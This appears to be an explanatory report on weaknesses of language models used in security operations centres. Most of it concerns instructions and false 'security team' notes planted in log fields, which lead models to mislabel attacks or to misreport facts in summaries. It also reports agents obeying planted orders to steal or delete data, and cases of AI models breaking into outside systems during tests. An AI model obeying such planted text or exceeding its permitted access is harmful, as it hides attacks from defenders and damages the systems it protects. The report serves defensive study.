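# Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models Used in Cybersecurity

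## What language models do in security work and who can attack them

A large language model (LLM) is trained on text to continue or answer whatever text it receives. Security teams use LLMs to read logs, sort alerts, judge suspicious email, review code and test networks for weaknesses. Like any security tool, an LLM can be attacked. An attacker may trick it into overlooking a break-in, stop it from working, extract secrets from it or turn it against the network it protects. Most of the underlying weaknesses are common to all LLMs. Security work differs in that the logs, emails and files the models examine are traces of what attackers did, so attackers wrote much of what the models read.

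Much of this work happens in a security operations centre (SOC), the team and systems that watch an organisation's networks for attacks and respond to them. SOCs have far more to read than they can manage. Security teams never investigate or validate 55% of their alerts, according to a survey by the vendor Dropzone AI that ITPro covered in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (November 2026). Dropzone sells a product for this problem, which is a reason to treat the figure with caution, but the backlog is the main reason SOCs want software that can read this material.

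### Five jobs

Security teams most commonly use language models to read logs and alerts. A log is a computer's running record of events such as sign-ins and web requests, and an alert is the notice that monitoring software raises when some of those events look like an attack. In *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), 56% of security practitioners said their teams use generative AI to analyse logs. The next step is triage, which means sorting alerts into those that need attention and those that do not. Google sells an agent for this, which is a model that can use tools over several steps, for example to run commands or change settings. The agent takes an alert, gathers related evidence and returns a verdict with an explanation. According to Google's own figures in *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* (Ramsey and Chakravarty, 2026),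 the agent has handled over 5 million alerts and takes 60 seconds to do an analysis that typically takes a person 30 minutes.

Models also examine suspicious email and files. When an employee reports a message as possible phishing, Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent uses an LLM to work out the message's purpose and classifies it as a real threat or a false alarm. Malware analysts give a model the code of a suspicious file and ask what the code would do if it ran.

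In code review, the model looks for mistakes that an attacker could use. For example, if a programmer changes a login page so that the site puts whatever a visitor types straight into a database command, the model should point out that a visitor could now type a command of their own. This flaw is known as SQL injection.

Testing means attacking one's own systems, with permission, before an attacker does. Bromiley found that 61% of practitioners use AI in this "red team" work, up from 33% in 2025. Some of this testing avoids live systems. Google had an agent study reports of an attack on the software library Axios, simulate the stages of that attack in synthetic logs and run Google's detection rules over them. Ramsey and Chakravarty report that the rules caught the middle stages but missed the initial entry and the final outbound connection. Other agents probe live systems, where the top concern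 in Bromiley's survey, at 52%, is keeping an automated attack from doing real damage.

The fifth job is answering analysts' questions, such as whether the organisation has encountered a certain internet address before. The software searches a store of old incident reports and threat intelligence, and the model writes an answer from the closest passages. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation. HuntGPT, an early related system, let analysts query an anomaly detector in plain language. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that HuntGPT cut investigation time by 37% in an evaluation of limited scale.

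### Why a model can mistake evidence for orders

In each of these jobs, ordinary software assembles a single text for the model. The text usually begins with the system prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions, such as to label each log entry benign or malicious. The analyst's question follows, and then the logs, email or code. All of it must fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, then repeatedly calculates which token is likely to come next and adds one. The instructions and the evidence go through the same calculation. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that "there is only ever 'next token'".

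Telephone networks once had a related flaw. They carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts that a redesign fixed this by moving the control signals onto a separate channel. The programmer of the login page can also protect the database by sending the command and the visitor's input separately, so that the database never runs the input as a command.

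LLM developers have no equivalent to the defense that prevents SQL injection. They can put tags around outside material, train a model to give more weight to its system prompt, or scan for suspicious phrases, and some of these measures reduce the risk. David C objects that they all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none, and he thinks prompt injection may never be preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

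Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow someone else's instructions instead of the deployer's. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, divides it by who supplies the text. In direct prompt injection, the user types text that overrides instructions the model should trust more. In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user or deployer hides instructions in material the model reads. In David C's example, the victim is a recruiter using a model to review CVs, and the attacker is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it.

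A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks overlap with direct injection, and people often use the terms loosely. For example, a user who gets an email-sorting tool to ignore its deployer's instructions and write poems has carried out a direct injection but not a jailbreak, because the model wasn't trained to refuse to write poems. Getting a model to write ransomware is a jailbreak, whether or not there was a system prompt to override.

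### One web request, followed to the end

Say an attacker is probing an online shop for a flaw. The attacker's machine sends the shop's server a request with a piece of database command tucked into the page address. The server replies, perhaps with an error, and writes an entry in its log. A collector program copies the entry into the SOC's log store, a searchable database that usually goes by the name SIEM (security information and event management). So far nobody has read anything. The entry now looks something like this:

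| Field in the log entry | Who chose the contents |
|---|---|
| Time of the request | The server |
| Source address | The server, from the connection; the attacker can choose which machine to send from but cannot write a sentence here |
| Page address requested | The attacker |
| Browser name ("user agent") | The attacker, since any program can send any name |
| Referring page | The attacker |
| Username tried at login | The attacker |
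| Body of the request, if the server logs it | The attacker |
| Status code and size of the reply | The server, in response to the attacker |

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists fields that an attacker controls, including the page address, user agent, request body, attempted username and the names in DNS queries, which are lookups that turn a site's name into a numerical address. Several of these fields can hold a sentence or two of ordinary English.

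Later, when an analyst asks for a summary of the past hour or a detection rule fires, software pulls a batch of entries from the store, converts them to text and places them in the context window after the system prompt. If the attacker put a sentence addressed to the model in the browser name, the model receives it a few lines below its real instructions. The model then produces a label, summary or recommendation, which the analyst often reads instead of the entries themselves. This output can leave out the information in the table's second column, so facts that the server recorded and claims that the attacker made up can appear in the same paragraph.

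Pandey and Bhujang assume an attacker with no password, no access to the internal network and no way to alter the log once the server has written it. The attacker has to know that an LLM reads the logs, but not how its prompt is worded. The server routinely logs hostile requests, so the request that carries the break-in attempt can also carry the sentence meant to excuse it. In their experiments, blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions mostly failed, while sentences written to look like a note from the security team often worked.

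### What an attacker can reach, and what it is worth

NIST sorts attackers' goals into four kinds: breaking a system's availability, integrity or privacy, and enabling misuse. In a security operations center, a loss of integrity means the tool misses an attack or takes a harmful action itself, and a loss of availability means its analysis halts. A loss of privacy means secrets are stolen, and misuse means the tool helps with an attack. The goals an attacker can hope to achieve depend on where they get in.

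Attackers can most easily reach a model through the material it examines, since outsiders write it. *SecureCAI* (Ali, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) lists logs, emails and the code of malware samples as separate routes, along with input so long that it pushes the system prompt out of the context window. The attacker usually wants a false negative, in which the model judges a malicious item harmless or never judges it at all. To prevent a verdict, an attacker can plant a hidden instruction to begin an endless task, or a refusal trigger, which is text that makes the model's safety training stop it from working on the material. If nobody notices that the verdict is missing, the attacker is about as well off as with a wrong one. Where the model has tools or can see confidential data, attackers can also use hidden instructions to try to make it take a harmful action or leak the data.

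The deployer's instructions belong to the company that runs the tool or the vendor that built it. An outsider normally can't edit them but can sometimes read them. NIST cites research in which a small set of fixed questions extracted more than 60% of system prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. If a system prompt spells out which signs count as suspicious, an attacker who obtains it learns which signs to avoid.

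Many more people contribute to the stored knowledge and the training data. Analysts write the incident notes, outside suppliers and volunteers contribute threat intelligence, and model developers gather training text from the public web. Some tools also store corrections from their users. With Microsoft's agent, an analyst who disagrees with a verdict on an email can save the correction as a lesson, which the agent then applies to similar messages. Microsoft lets the analyst preview the lesson, runs basic checks on it and allows administrators to reject it. These safeguards matter because one bad lesson could lead the agent to clear a whole family of phishing emails. In general, a falsehood planted in a knowledge base or a training set is useful to attackers because it can make a tool miss the same kind of attack repeatedly, whereas an instruction planted in a log affects only one analysis.

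Tools are different because an attacker can use only those the deployer has given the model. David C calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a trusted assistant that a stranger can persuade to use its privileges for them. He advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. In that case, an attacker could use Microsoft's email agent to read reported messages and change the status of alerts. An attacker who hijacked an agent that can run commands could steal passwords or damage a server.

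The last potential attacker is the user, who may be an analyst, an intruder with an analyst's stolen account, or a criminal with an ordinary subscription to a public model. A user can ask for secrets in the context window or for help with an attack. Developers struggle to handle requests for help with an attack because many are dual-use, meaning that a defender and an attacker could make them in the same words. For example, someone who asks how to exploit a flaw may be about to patch it.

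### How far the tools have spread

By 2026 most security teams had language models. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, surveyed 444 practitioners and found that 79% used AI or machine-learning tools, though only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. The 79% includes older kinds of machine learning, but two surveys that asked specifically about generative AI found similar figures. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that 77% of organisations have generative AI in their security tools, though some respondents may not know which kind of AI they have. In Bromiley's survey, 41% used generative AI for security tasks under a strict policy and another 39% used it informally with no policy.

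The figures for agents are less settled. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* reported in November 2026 that 74% of the 534 security and IT leaders polled by the security startup Strike48 had deployed agents in their SOC, up from 36% in May. Dropzone's survey, the same month, found only 39% using AI in full production. "Deployed" can include a trial in one part of the SOC, which may explain much of the difference. Both companies sell such agents.

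Most teams still have a person oversee what their AI does. In Darktrace's survey, 70% let AI act only with human approval, 13% let it only make recommendations, and 14% let it take some remedial actions by itself. Strike48's respondents allowed more autonomy, with 30% giving agents high or full autonomy, 23% letting them act within set boundaries, and 47% having humans carry out or approve each action. Bromiley found that 7% called their deployment fully autonomous. Perceptions also differed by role. In Darktrace's data, 18% of security chiefs believed their AI had high autonomy, compared with 9% of the threat analysts who work with it.

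These figures probably understate how much the tools decide alone, because people tend to think of "action" as blocking an account or cutting off a machine, but closing an alert is also an action. Microsoft's agent leaves an incident open for an analyst when it judges the alert malicious, but closes it without asking anyone when it judges the alert a false alarm. Nobody therefore has to check the attacks that the agent mistakes for false alarms, including those designed to fool it. Teams can audit closed alerts, and many do check their AI in some form. Among Bromiley's respondents, 52% run periodic reviews and 41% run AI analyses in parallel with traditional systems. But only 25% track recall, the share of real threats that the AI caught, so most have no running measure that would show if an agent began to close real attacks.

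## How the risks differ from those of general-purpose assistants

Seven features of security work could make the weaknesses that all language models share more dangerous: hostile input is normal, filters can delete evidence, attacks are rare, missed attacks can cause serious harm, attackers can practice beforehand, the tools often hold high privileges, and safety training can interfere with the job. General-purpose assistants share most of these features to some extent. The rarity of attacks matters most, because it lets a tool fail badly without anyone noticing. High privileges are the least distinctive feature, since many general-purpose agents now have them too.

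### Hostile input is normal

An attacker who wants to plant text in what a general-purpose assistant reads usually has to put up a web page or document and hope that someone's assistant opens it. When a security model reads a company's server logs, the attacker can instead probe the servers, and the logs will carry the text to the model. Pandey and Bhujang call this a "zero-cost delivery channel".

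Email is an exception, because anyone can also write to an ordinary assistant that reads an inbox. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from the AI developer Anthropic, warns that an attacker can send one message to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it.

Hostile input is normal for language models used in cybersecurity, but it isn't always most of what they read. Malware samples and reported phishing emails are often hostile, while nearly all raw log entries come from harmless traffic. The designer of a log reader still has to assume that any entry might be an attack.

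### Filters can delete evidence

A filter can remove a sentence addressed to the model from a web page about recipes without any loss to the user, but removing the same sentence from a log may hide part of the attack from the analyst.

Pandey and Bhujang tested a filter of this kind on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. When they added notes that falsely claimed to come from the security team, the undefended model labelled 68% of malicious entries benign. Putting tags around each field and telling the model not to trust the contents cut this to 15%. Adding a keyword filter gave no measurable benefit, as the figure was then 22%, though the gap is close to the margin of error. The filter did better against fake end-of-log markers, which corrupted 75% of summaries with tags alone and 27% with the filter. The scores count only successful injections, so they don't measure how much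 evidence the filter destroyed.

Some general-purpose agents have a similar problem. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) studied skill files, which users install to teach an agent a new task. A skill file consists entirely of instructions, so a filter that looks for instructions can't separate planted ones from the rest.

For a security team, keeping the entry intact works better than deletion. The team can then treat a note saying that it has approved the traffic as a sign of attack, because ordinary browsers don't identify themselves that way.

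### Attacks are rare

Suppose a tool reads 1,000,000 events in a day, of which 100 are malicious. It flags 90% of the malicious events (its detection rate) and 1% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). It therefore flags 90 attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless events, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. Now suppose that all 100 malicious events carry planted text, which cuts the detection rate to 30%.

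| Illustrative day | No planted text | Planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 90 | 30 |
| Attacks missed | 10 | 70 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Total alerts | 10,089 | 10,029 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.89% | 0.30% |
| Share of all events judged correctly | 98.999% | 98.993% |

The tool misses seven times as many attacks, but the alert count falls by only 60, or 0.6%. Even if traffic never changed and each harmless event had an independent 1% chance of triggering an alert, the count would typically vary by about 100 from day to day. Real traffic varies much more. If only five of the attacks carried planted text, the expected drop would be three alerts.

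Few teams can investigate every alert, so they may not notice that fewer turn out to be real. If confirmed attacks fell from 90 to 30, even a team that investigated them all could not tell from the count alone whether the tool was missing attacks or there were fewer that day. To find out, the team has to measure detection directly, for example by running test attacks and counting how many the tool flags.

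In 2026, Anthropic searched for cases in which its own models had broken into outside systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. That search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, which staff found a few weeks later while gathering material for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A reviewer that wrongly flagged 1% of those 9.2 million transcripts would have raised about 92,000 false alarms while finding the four incidents.

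### Misses are expensive

A false alarm usually takes a few minutes of an analyst's time, while a missed break-in can cost a company a great deal. If a miss costs M, a false alarm costs F, and an event has probability p of being malicious, flagging the event is cheaper whenever pM is greater than (1 − p)F. If, again only as an illustration, a miss costs $100,000 and a false alarm costs $20, the tool should flag anything with more than about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being malicious. In the example above, planted text leaves the cost of false alarms at about $200,000 but causes 60 extra misses, which cost $6 million.

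This asymmetry should help defenders. Planted text that makes an attack look only probably harmless won't get it past a tool with such a low threshold. But a model that just answers "benign" or "malicious" has no such threshold unless its designer adds one.

The asymmetry has limits. A false alarm is harmful if the tool responds by cutting off a hospital's server, and too many minor ones leave analysts with no time for the real attacks. Most intrusions take several steps, so a tool that misses one may still catch a later one, as Google's rules did in the Axios simulation. General-purpose agents can also make harmful mistakes, such as sending a payment to a thief. The victim can find that payment on a bank statement, but if a tool marks an attack as benign, people may never look at the evidence again.

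### Attackers can rehearse

An adaptive attacker tests an attack against the defence, or a copy of it, and then revises the attack. Many security products run on models that anyone can rent, so an attacker can try different wordings in private and send only the one that works. This method is well suited to attacking code review, because the attacker can test a malicious change on a public model before submitting it.

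Attacks developed on an inexact copy of the target can still work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest run by the security firm Gray Swan, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Some of the winning strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several families of models. Contestants could reuse attacks that had worked on other models, which may make attacks look more transferable than they are.

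Attackers can practice attacks on a consumer assistant more easily than on a model used in a security operations center (SOC), because they can open an account with the assistant. The SOC's system prompt, log format and other detectors are usually private.

If each try succeeds with probability q, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

With q at 1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent tries, but tries are often not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The formula predicts 38% after ten tries and 99% after a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. This is probably because 4.7% is an average over easy targets, which fall early, and hard ones,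 where more tries add little.

Small changes to an attack may not produce independent tries either. Schmotz and colleagues placed malicious instructions at five different lines of a skill file. The success rate against Opus 4.5 was 15.9% for single runs and 19.4% for the best of five. If the tries were independent, the best-of-five rate would be about 58%. The two measured rates come from somewhat different sets of attacks, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The formula's estimate can also be too low, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next try.

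In a live SOC, repeated tries can hurt the attacker, because the attacker rarely sees the verdict and each failed try adds another attack to the logs. If planted text has cut the detection rate to 30% and an intruder needs five steps to go unseen, the same formula gives an 83% chance that the tool flags at least one. That estimate is too high if all five steps carry the same planted text, since wording that fools a model once will probably fool it again. Rehearsal lets attackers find that wording before the defender has seen anything.

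### High privileges

A hijacked security agent might be able to lock accounts or disconnect machines, but general-purpose agents can also do serious damage. Schmotz and colleagues tested coding agents that run in environments that can hold private files, email and passwords. Some of these agents obeyed planted instructions to steal data, delete files or encrypt them as ransomware does.

Many security models have no such powers. Pandey and Bhujang's could only label, summarise and recommend, and most organisations in Darktrace's survey let AI act only with human approval. Security tools are therefore not more privileged in general, but the ones that can act often have wider reach. A coding agent typically works with one developer's access, while a security agent may have some control over every machine it protects. It may also be able to close the alerts that would reveal that it has been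 hijacked.

### Safety training can interfere

AI developers train their models to refuse to help with attacks, and some add separate filters, called classifiers, that block risky requests. These safeguards cause few problems for someone planning a holiday but many for penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, because most of their requests could also serve an attacker.

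Filters seem to hinder legitimate security work more than the models' training does. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a set of 61 permitted security requests, such as testing a website for weaknesses, and ran each ten times with the extra filters off. The model helped 98.4% of the time. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the filters on the newer Fable 5.2 block penetration testing and exploit writing, though they block about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than those on Fable 5.1. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a similar problem. Bensinger's *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (2026) quotes the company's warning that extra checks "can sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity".

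Defenders can get around some of this. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites security organisations to apply for Mythos, which is the same model with looser safeguards. For those without access, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers any cybersecurity request that Fable's filter blocks, and it may be easier to hijack. In one test of Fable 5.1, Gray Swan used an automated attacker that had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios it then attacked. The filter sent about 64% of requests to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was among these rather than the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

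Anthropic found no such gap on a broader set of attacks, which succeeded about equally rarely against both models. Still, the ordinary material of security work sets off cybersecurity filters, so a security team could often get the older model without choosing it. An attacker can also plant text to set off a refusal.

### What defenders have in their favour

Security verdicts can often be checked against facts. If a log contains a note that the traffic belongs to an approved test, someone can look up whether a test was scheduled. A general-purpose assistant that has read a planted restaurant review has no comparable record to consult. Pandey and Bhujang recommend requiring a model to cite the specific fields behind any benign verdict. Software could then reject a verdict that rests only on fields the attacker wrote.

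Designers can also make a security model more suspicious, as the fall from 68% to 15% suggests, although that defence combined a warning with tags. Warnings help general-purpose agents too. Across three models in Schmotz and colleagues' tests, a policy that forbade the planted action cut the rate at which agents carried it out from 47% to 26%. But suspicion can also cause false alarms. When the researchers had models screen skill files, most also rejected files whose unusual instructions a policy had expressly allowed. Such errors would be a serious problem in a consumer assistant, but a security team can often accept them because false alarms do little harm in its work.

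Most defenders also keep other detectors. A conventional rule that searches for database commands doesn't interpret English, so a reassuring note has no effect on it. If such a rule independently caught half of the 70 attacks that the model missed in the illustrative example, 35 would remain undetected. This benefit disappears if the same model triages the rule's alerts and closes them.

### Results for general-purpose agents

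Tests of general-purpose agents in 2026 produced very different attack success rates. *INFUSE*, an October benchmark of indirect prompt injection, gives two rates for the same runs because a language model classified more attacks as successful than fixed rules did. The table's figures for Fable 5.1 exclude Anthropic's optional defences against injection.

| Test | What the attacker had | Attack success rate |
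|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Public contest, 13 models | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |
| *INFUSE* (2026) | Benchmark attacks on undefended agents | 19.6% of runs as judged by a language model, 15.4% by fixed rules |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | Known attacks that had worked on several models | 0.1% after 1 try, 0.7% after 10, 1.0% after 15 |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | Automated attacker that had rehearsed on the test, 200 tries per scenario | 57% of tries, with at least one success in 38 of 40 scenarios |

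In the test with known attacks, the success rate after 15 tries was 9.2% against the best rival model and between 24% and 53% against most rivals. In the test with a rehearsed attacker, Anthropic's optional checks on incoming material cut the success rate per try from 57% to 13%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because real attackers usually don't know the target deployment, and they risk detection with every try. Those limits apply less to a criminal who has bought the same security product as the victim.

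The success rate of attacks on a single model can vary widely between tests. Attackers beat Opus 4.5 in 0.5% of attempts in the public contest, 4.7% with Gray Swan's strong attacks and 15.9% with malicious skill files. The type of task also matters. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test. When it operated a computer through its screen, however, attackers succeeded on the first attempt in 17.8% of cases and within 200 attempts in 78.6%. Tests also change over time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts against Opus 5, but the rate was 4.8% in Anthropic's September figures, after the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

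The difference between Fable 5.1's 0.1% and the 68% in the log experiment therefore does not show that security tools are hundreds of times more vulnerable. The log experiment used a much weaker model and counted a wrong label as a success, whereas the contest required a harmful action and, in most scenarios, a final answer that hid it. On the other hand, the contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while Pandey and Bhujang assumed an attacker who had never seen the prompt.

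The general-purpose tests mostly measure whether an agent obeys planted instructions. They also leave out attacks that use false claims, which matter a great deal in security. A model could ignore every instruction in a log and still believe a false statement there, such as that the traffic came from an approved test. The notes that fooled GPT-4o mini relied on claims of this kind. A good score on an injection benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model will correctly judge false information planted by an attacker.

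## Instructions planted in logs and alerts

An attacker can plant text for a SOC's language model in any log field the attacker fills in, such as a browser name, a page address or an attempted username. DNS queries can also carry planted text, because malware inside a network can look up any name its author chooses. An outsider can often trigger a lookup by sending email from a domain whose name contains the text, since many mail servers check the sender's domain. A DNS name has less room than a browser name, with a limit of about 250 characters and normally no spaces.

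Some log fields hold more text than their documentation suggests. Tom Neaves, a consultant at the security company LevelBlue, read that Windows usernames could have at most 20 characters. He then tried to log in with 120 characters in the username field and another 120 in the domain field. The Windows security log kept all 240, according to his account in LevelBlue's *Scenario 3*.

Alerts often include fields from the log entries behind them, so planted text can also reach a model that triages alerts, but only if software first selects the entry. In Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel*, researchers built a log assistant that searched for entries matching an analyst's question, and planted text in a browser name. The attack failed whenever the search missed the planted entry. The search was hard to predict. Among 50 entries, it always found a plain planted entry and never found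 one worded like a security alert, while among 100 entries it did the reverse.

Log text can also make an agent run commands, as Shah (2026) showed in *LogJack*. But planted text can do harm even if the model only labels, summarises or advises.

### Four kinds of planted text

Pandey and Bhujang tested four kinds of text on GPT-4o mini:

- **Direct overrides** order the model to ignore its instructions and call the entry benign.
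- **False authority** is a note that claims to come from a SOC administrator or team lead who has already cleared the entry.
- **Format imitation** copies the marks that software uses to end a log, then adds a made-up verdict, which therefore seems to come from outside the log.
- **Disguised overrides** are orders with a prefix that makes them look like encoded data.

Pandey and Bhujang tested the model under 48 conditions, which covered three tasks (labelling a log entry, summarising it and recommending a response) and four levels of defence. For each condition, they generated 200 artificial entries, 120 of which recorded attacks such as SQL injection or password guessing. They planted text in one attacker-written field of each malicious entry, and the model read the entries one at a time.

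Direct overrides never changed a label, and disguised overrides failed at all three jobs. False authority worked much better. Under the simplest prompt, the model labelled 68% of the malicious entries containing such notes benign, or about 82 of 120. Pandey and Bhujang report no results for malicious entries without planted text, but the entries containing overrides serve as a rough control. The model labelled none of them benign, so it could evidently recognise the attacks. The false notes therefore probably explain nearly all of the 82 errors.

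Pandey and Bhujang think the model still notices the attack but gives it less weight because of the note. This is plausible because SOCs often close alerts for the kinds of reasons the notes give, such as a scan being part of an approved test or a strange program belonging to the maintenance team. A human analyst would accept such an explanation from the company's own ticket system, but the model gets it from a browser name supplied by a stranger, and under the simplest prompt little in the text distinguishes the two sources.

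Format imitation exploits how the software assembles the prompt. The simplest assembly method joins all the fields as plain text, so a fake end marker looks much like a real one. The input then appears to the model as a finished log followed by a conclusion, and the model's summary may well agree with that conclusion.

The table shows how often false authority and format imitation succeeded. For labels, success means the model called a malicious entry benign. For advice, it means the model recommended no action or discouraged escalation. The last column averages all four kinds of planted text across the three jobs.

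| Defence | Labels: false authority | Labels: format imitation | Summaries: false authority | Summaries: format imitation | Advice: false authority | Advice: format imitation | Average, all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest prompt | 68% | 17% | 49% | 96% | 34% | 39% | 26.6% |
| Tags and a warning | 15% | 17% | 44% | 75% | 11% | 37% | 17.3% |
| Tags, warning and keyword filter | 22% | 22% | 35% | 27% | 21% | 8% | 13.2% |
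| Tags, warning and fixed answers | 33% | 16% | 24% | 38% | 20% | 10% | 11.8% |

### Why summaries fail more than labels

Under the simplest prompt, format imitation corrupted 96% of summaries but only 17% of labels. To choose a label, the model has to answer one question, and an obvious SQL injection mostly determines the answer. To write a summary, the model also has to decide which facts matter, what to leave out and how to express doubt. Pandey and Bhujang argue that planted text can influence any of these choices.

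The scoring explains part of the gap. A summary counted as corrupted if it accepted the planted instruction, left out the attack or reached a benign conclusion that the log contradicted, whereas a label counted only if it was "benign". But a looser standard for labels would not have closed the gap. Pandey and Bhujang also measured how often the model downgraded a label without going as far as "benign". The rate was below 8% in every condition, so including these labels would raise the 17% to less than 25%.

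Under the simplest prompt, false authority succeeded more often with labels than with summaries. This may be because a note that someone has cleared the entry bears directly on the label, while the model can still describe the attack in its summary and mention the clearance. When the prompt included tags and a warning, false authority succeeded more often with summaries, at 44% compared with 15% for labels.

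The corrupted summaries are hard to catch automatically. In the condition where format imitation succeeded 96% of the time, Pandey and Bhujang recorded an explicit "benign" label in 0% of summaries. The model usually left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. A monitor that searched the output for the word "benign" would therefore have missed nearly every corrupted summary. The 0% figure may be slightly too low, since one corrupted summary they print says the entry "has been classified as benign". A better monitor would check whether the summary mentions the attacks that ordinary detection rules found in the same entries.

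### How well the four defences worked

The average success rate fell from 26.6% under the simplest prompt to 11.8% with fixed answers, which limited the model to set labels or prewritten sentences. This average understates the risk because half of the results come from direct and disguised overrides, which a real attacker would soon drop. Direct overrides succeeded at most 15% of the time, and disguised ones never worked. For false authority and format imitation alone, the average fell from 50.5% under the simplest prompt to 33.2% with tags and a warning. Fixed answers were no better than the filter against these two attacks, with averages of 23.5% and 22.5%.

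The best defence also depends on the job. Against false authority, for example, tags and a warning protected labels best, while fixed answers protected summaries best. A tool that does all three jobs might need a different defence for each, though some of the differences are small and each rate has a margin of error of roughly 7 to 9 percentage points.

Notes claiming false authority changed 15% of labels when the designers used tags and a warning, but 33% when they also restricted the model to fixed answers. The reason for the increase is unclear. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a choice between two answers makes the model more likely to defer to the note, but the labels they list include "suspicious" as well as "benign" and "malicious", so the model had a middle option. Fixed answers stop the model from writing a misleading explanation, but it can still choose the wrong answer. In the summary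 task, for example, it could pick a template that made the entry sound harmless.

Pandey and Bhujang never tested the filter and fixed answers together, though the combination might work better than either alone. They also included 80 harmless entries in each condition to expose any defence that calls everything malicious, but they don't report false-alarm rates for those entries. A SOC would need those rates to decide whether a defence is worth using.

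### When a summary changes the facts

An attacker can also make a model misreport facts that the attacker cannot alter in the log. In September 2025 Neaves demonstrated this with two ordinary server logs. According to LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, he planted instructions in a browser name, a page address and an attempted username, telling the model to replace the source address in its summary with a false one. Each time, the summary gave the false address, although the log still contained the true one.

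Neaves held back a Windows example until January 2026. In this scenario, the attacker wants analysts to investigate a payroll computer while the real attack continues elsewhere. Neaves made a failed login attempt with planted text in the overlong username and domain fields. The model's summary named the payroll computer, which had nothing to do with the login, as the source. It also gave a false address and advised the analyst to investigate it.

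Neaves asked Microsoft about the Windows log fields in case the company had overlooked their length. Microsoft's security response team decided that the issue, which concerned the log fields rather than an AI product, did not meet the threshold for immediate servicing. Neaves does not name the model he tested, and he wrote the system prompt himself, with no warning about untrusted text. LevelBlue reports one response for the Windows example and no success rate, so the example proves that the attack is possible but is little evidence of how often it would work.

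Instructions planted in a log have also worked against a commercial product. *The Trifecta*, from the security company Tenable, describes an attack on Gemini Cloud Assist, a Google tool that explains log entries to cloud customers. The researchers sent a web request whose browser name contained the punctuation that closes a field, followed by instructions. The model treated the instructions as separate from the log entry, much as in format imitation, and put a phishing link in its explanation. A customer could trigger this by pressing the button to explain the entry. The interface hid the planted text unless the customer expanded the details.

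Google responded by making links in log summaries unclickable. This removes the easiest route to the phishing page but would not by itself stop planted text from changing a summary's contents.

### Larger sets of logs

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, found much higher success rates than Pandey and Bhujang. They tested three production models on 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which contained attacks on the model. These tried to hide activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the output. Without special defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and 88.2% at most. Comparing the 83.4% with Pandey and Bhujang's 26.6% is misleading, because the attacks had different goals and the lower figure includes the failed overrides. Their 50.5% average for false authority and format imitation is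 a fairer comparison, though still a rough one.

Karanjai and colleagues also split instructions across several log entries. A filter that checks entries one by one may not flag any of them, but a model that reads them together can combine the parts. The attack succeeded 76.4% of the time. Logs suit this method because an attacker can create several entries by sending several requests. Pandey and Bhujang could not have observed this attack, because their model never received two entries together.

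Karanjai and colleagues report that combining a filter, a stronger prompt and output checks cut successful attacks by 90.4%, though 8.4% of attacks still got through. This large improvement is less reassuring if an attacker can rehearse on a copy of the defended tool.

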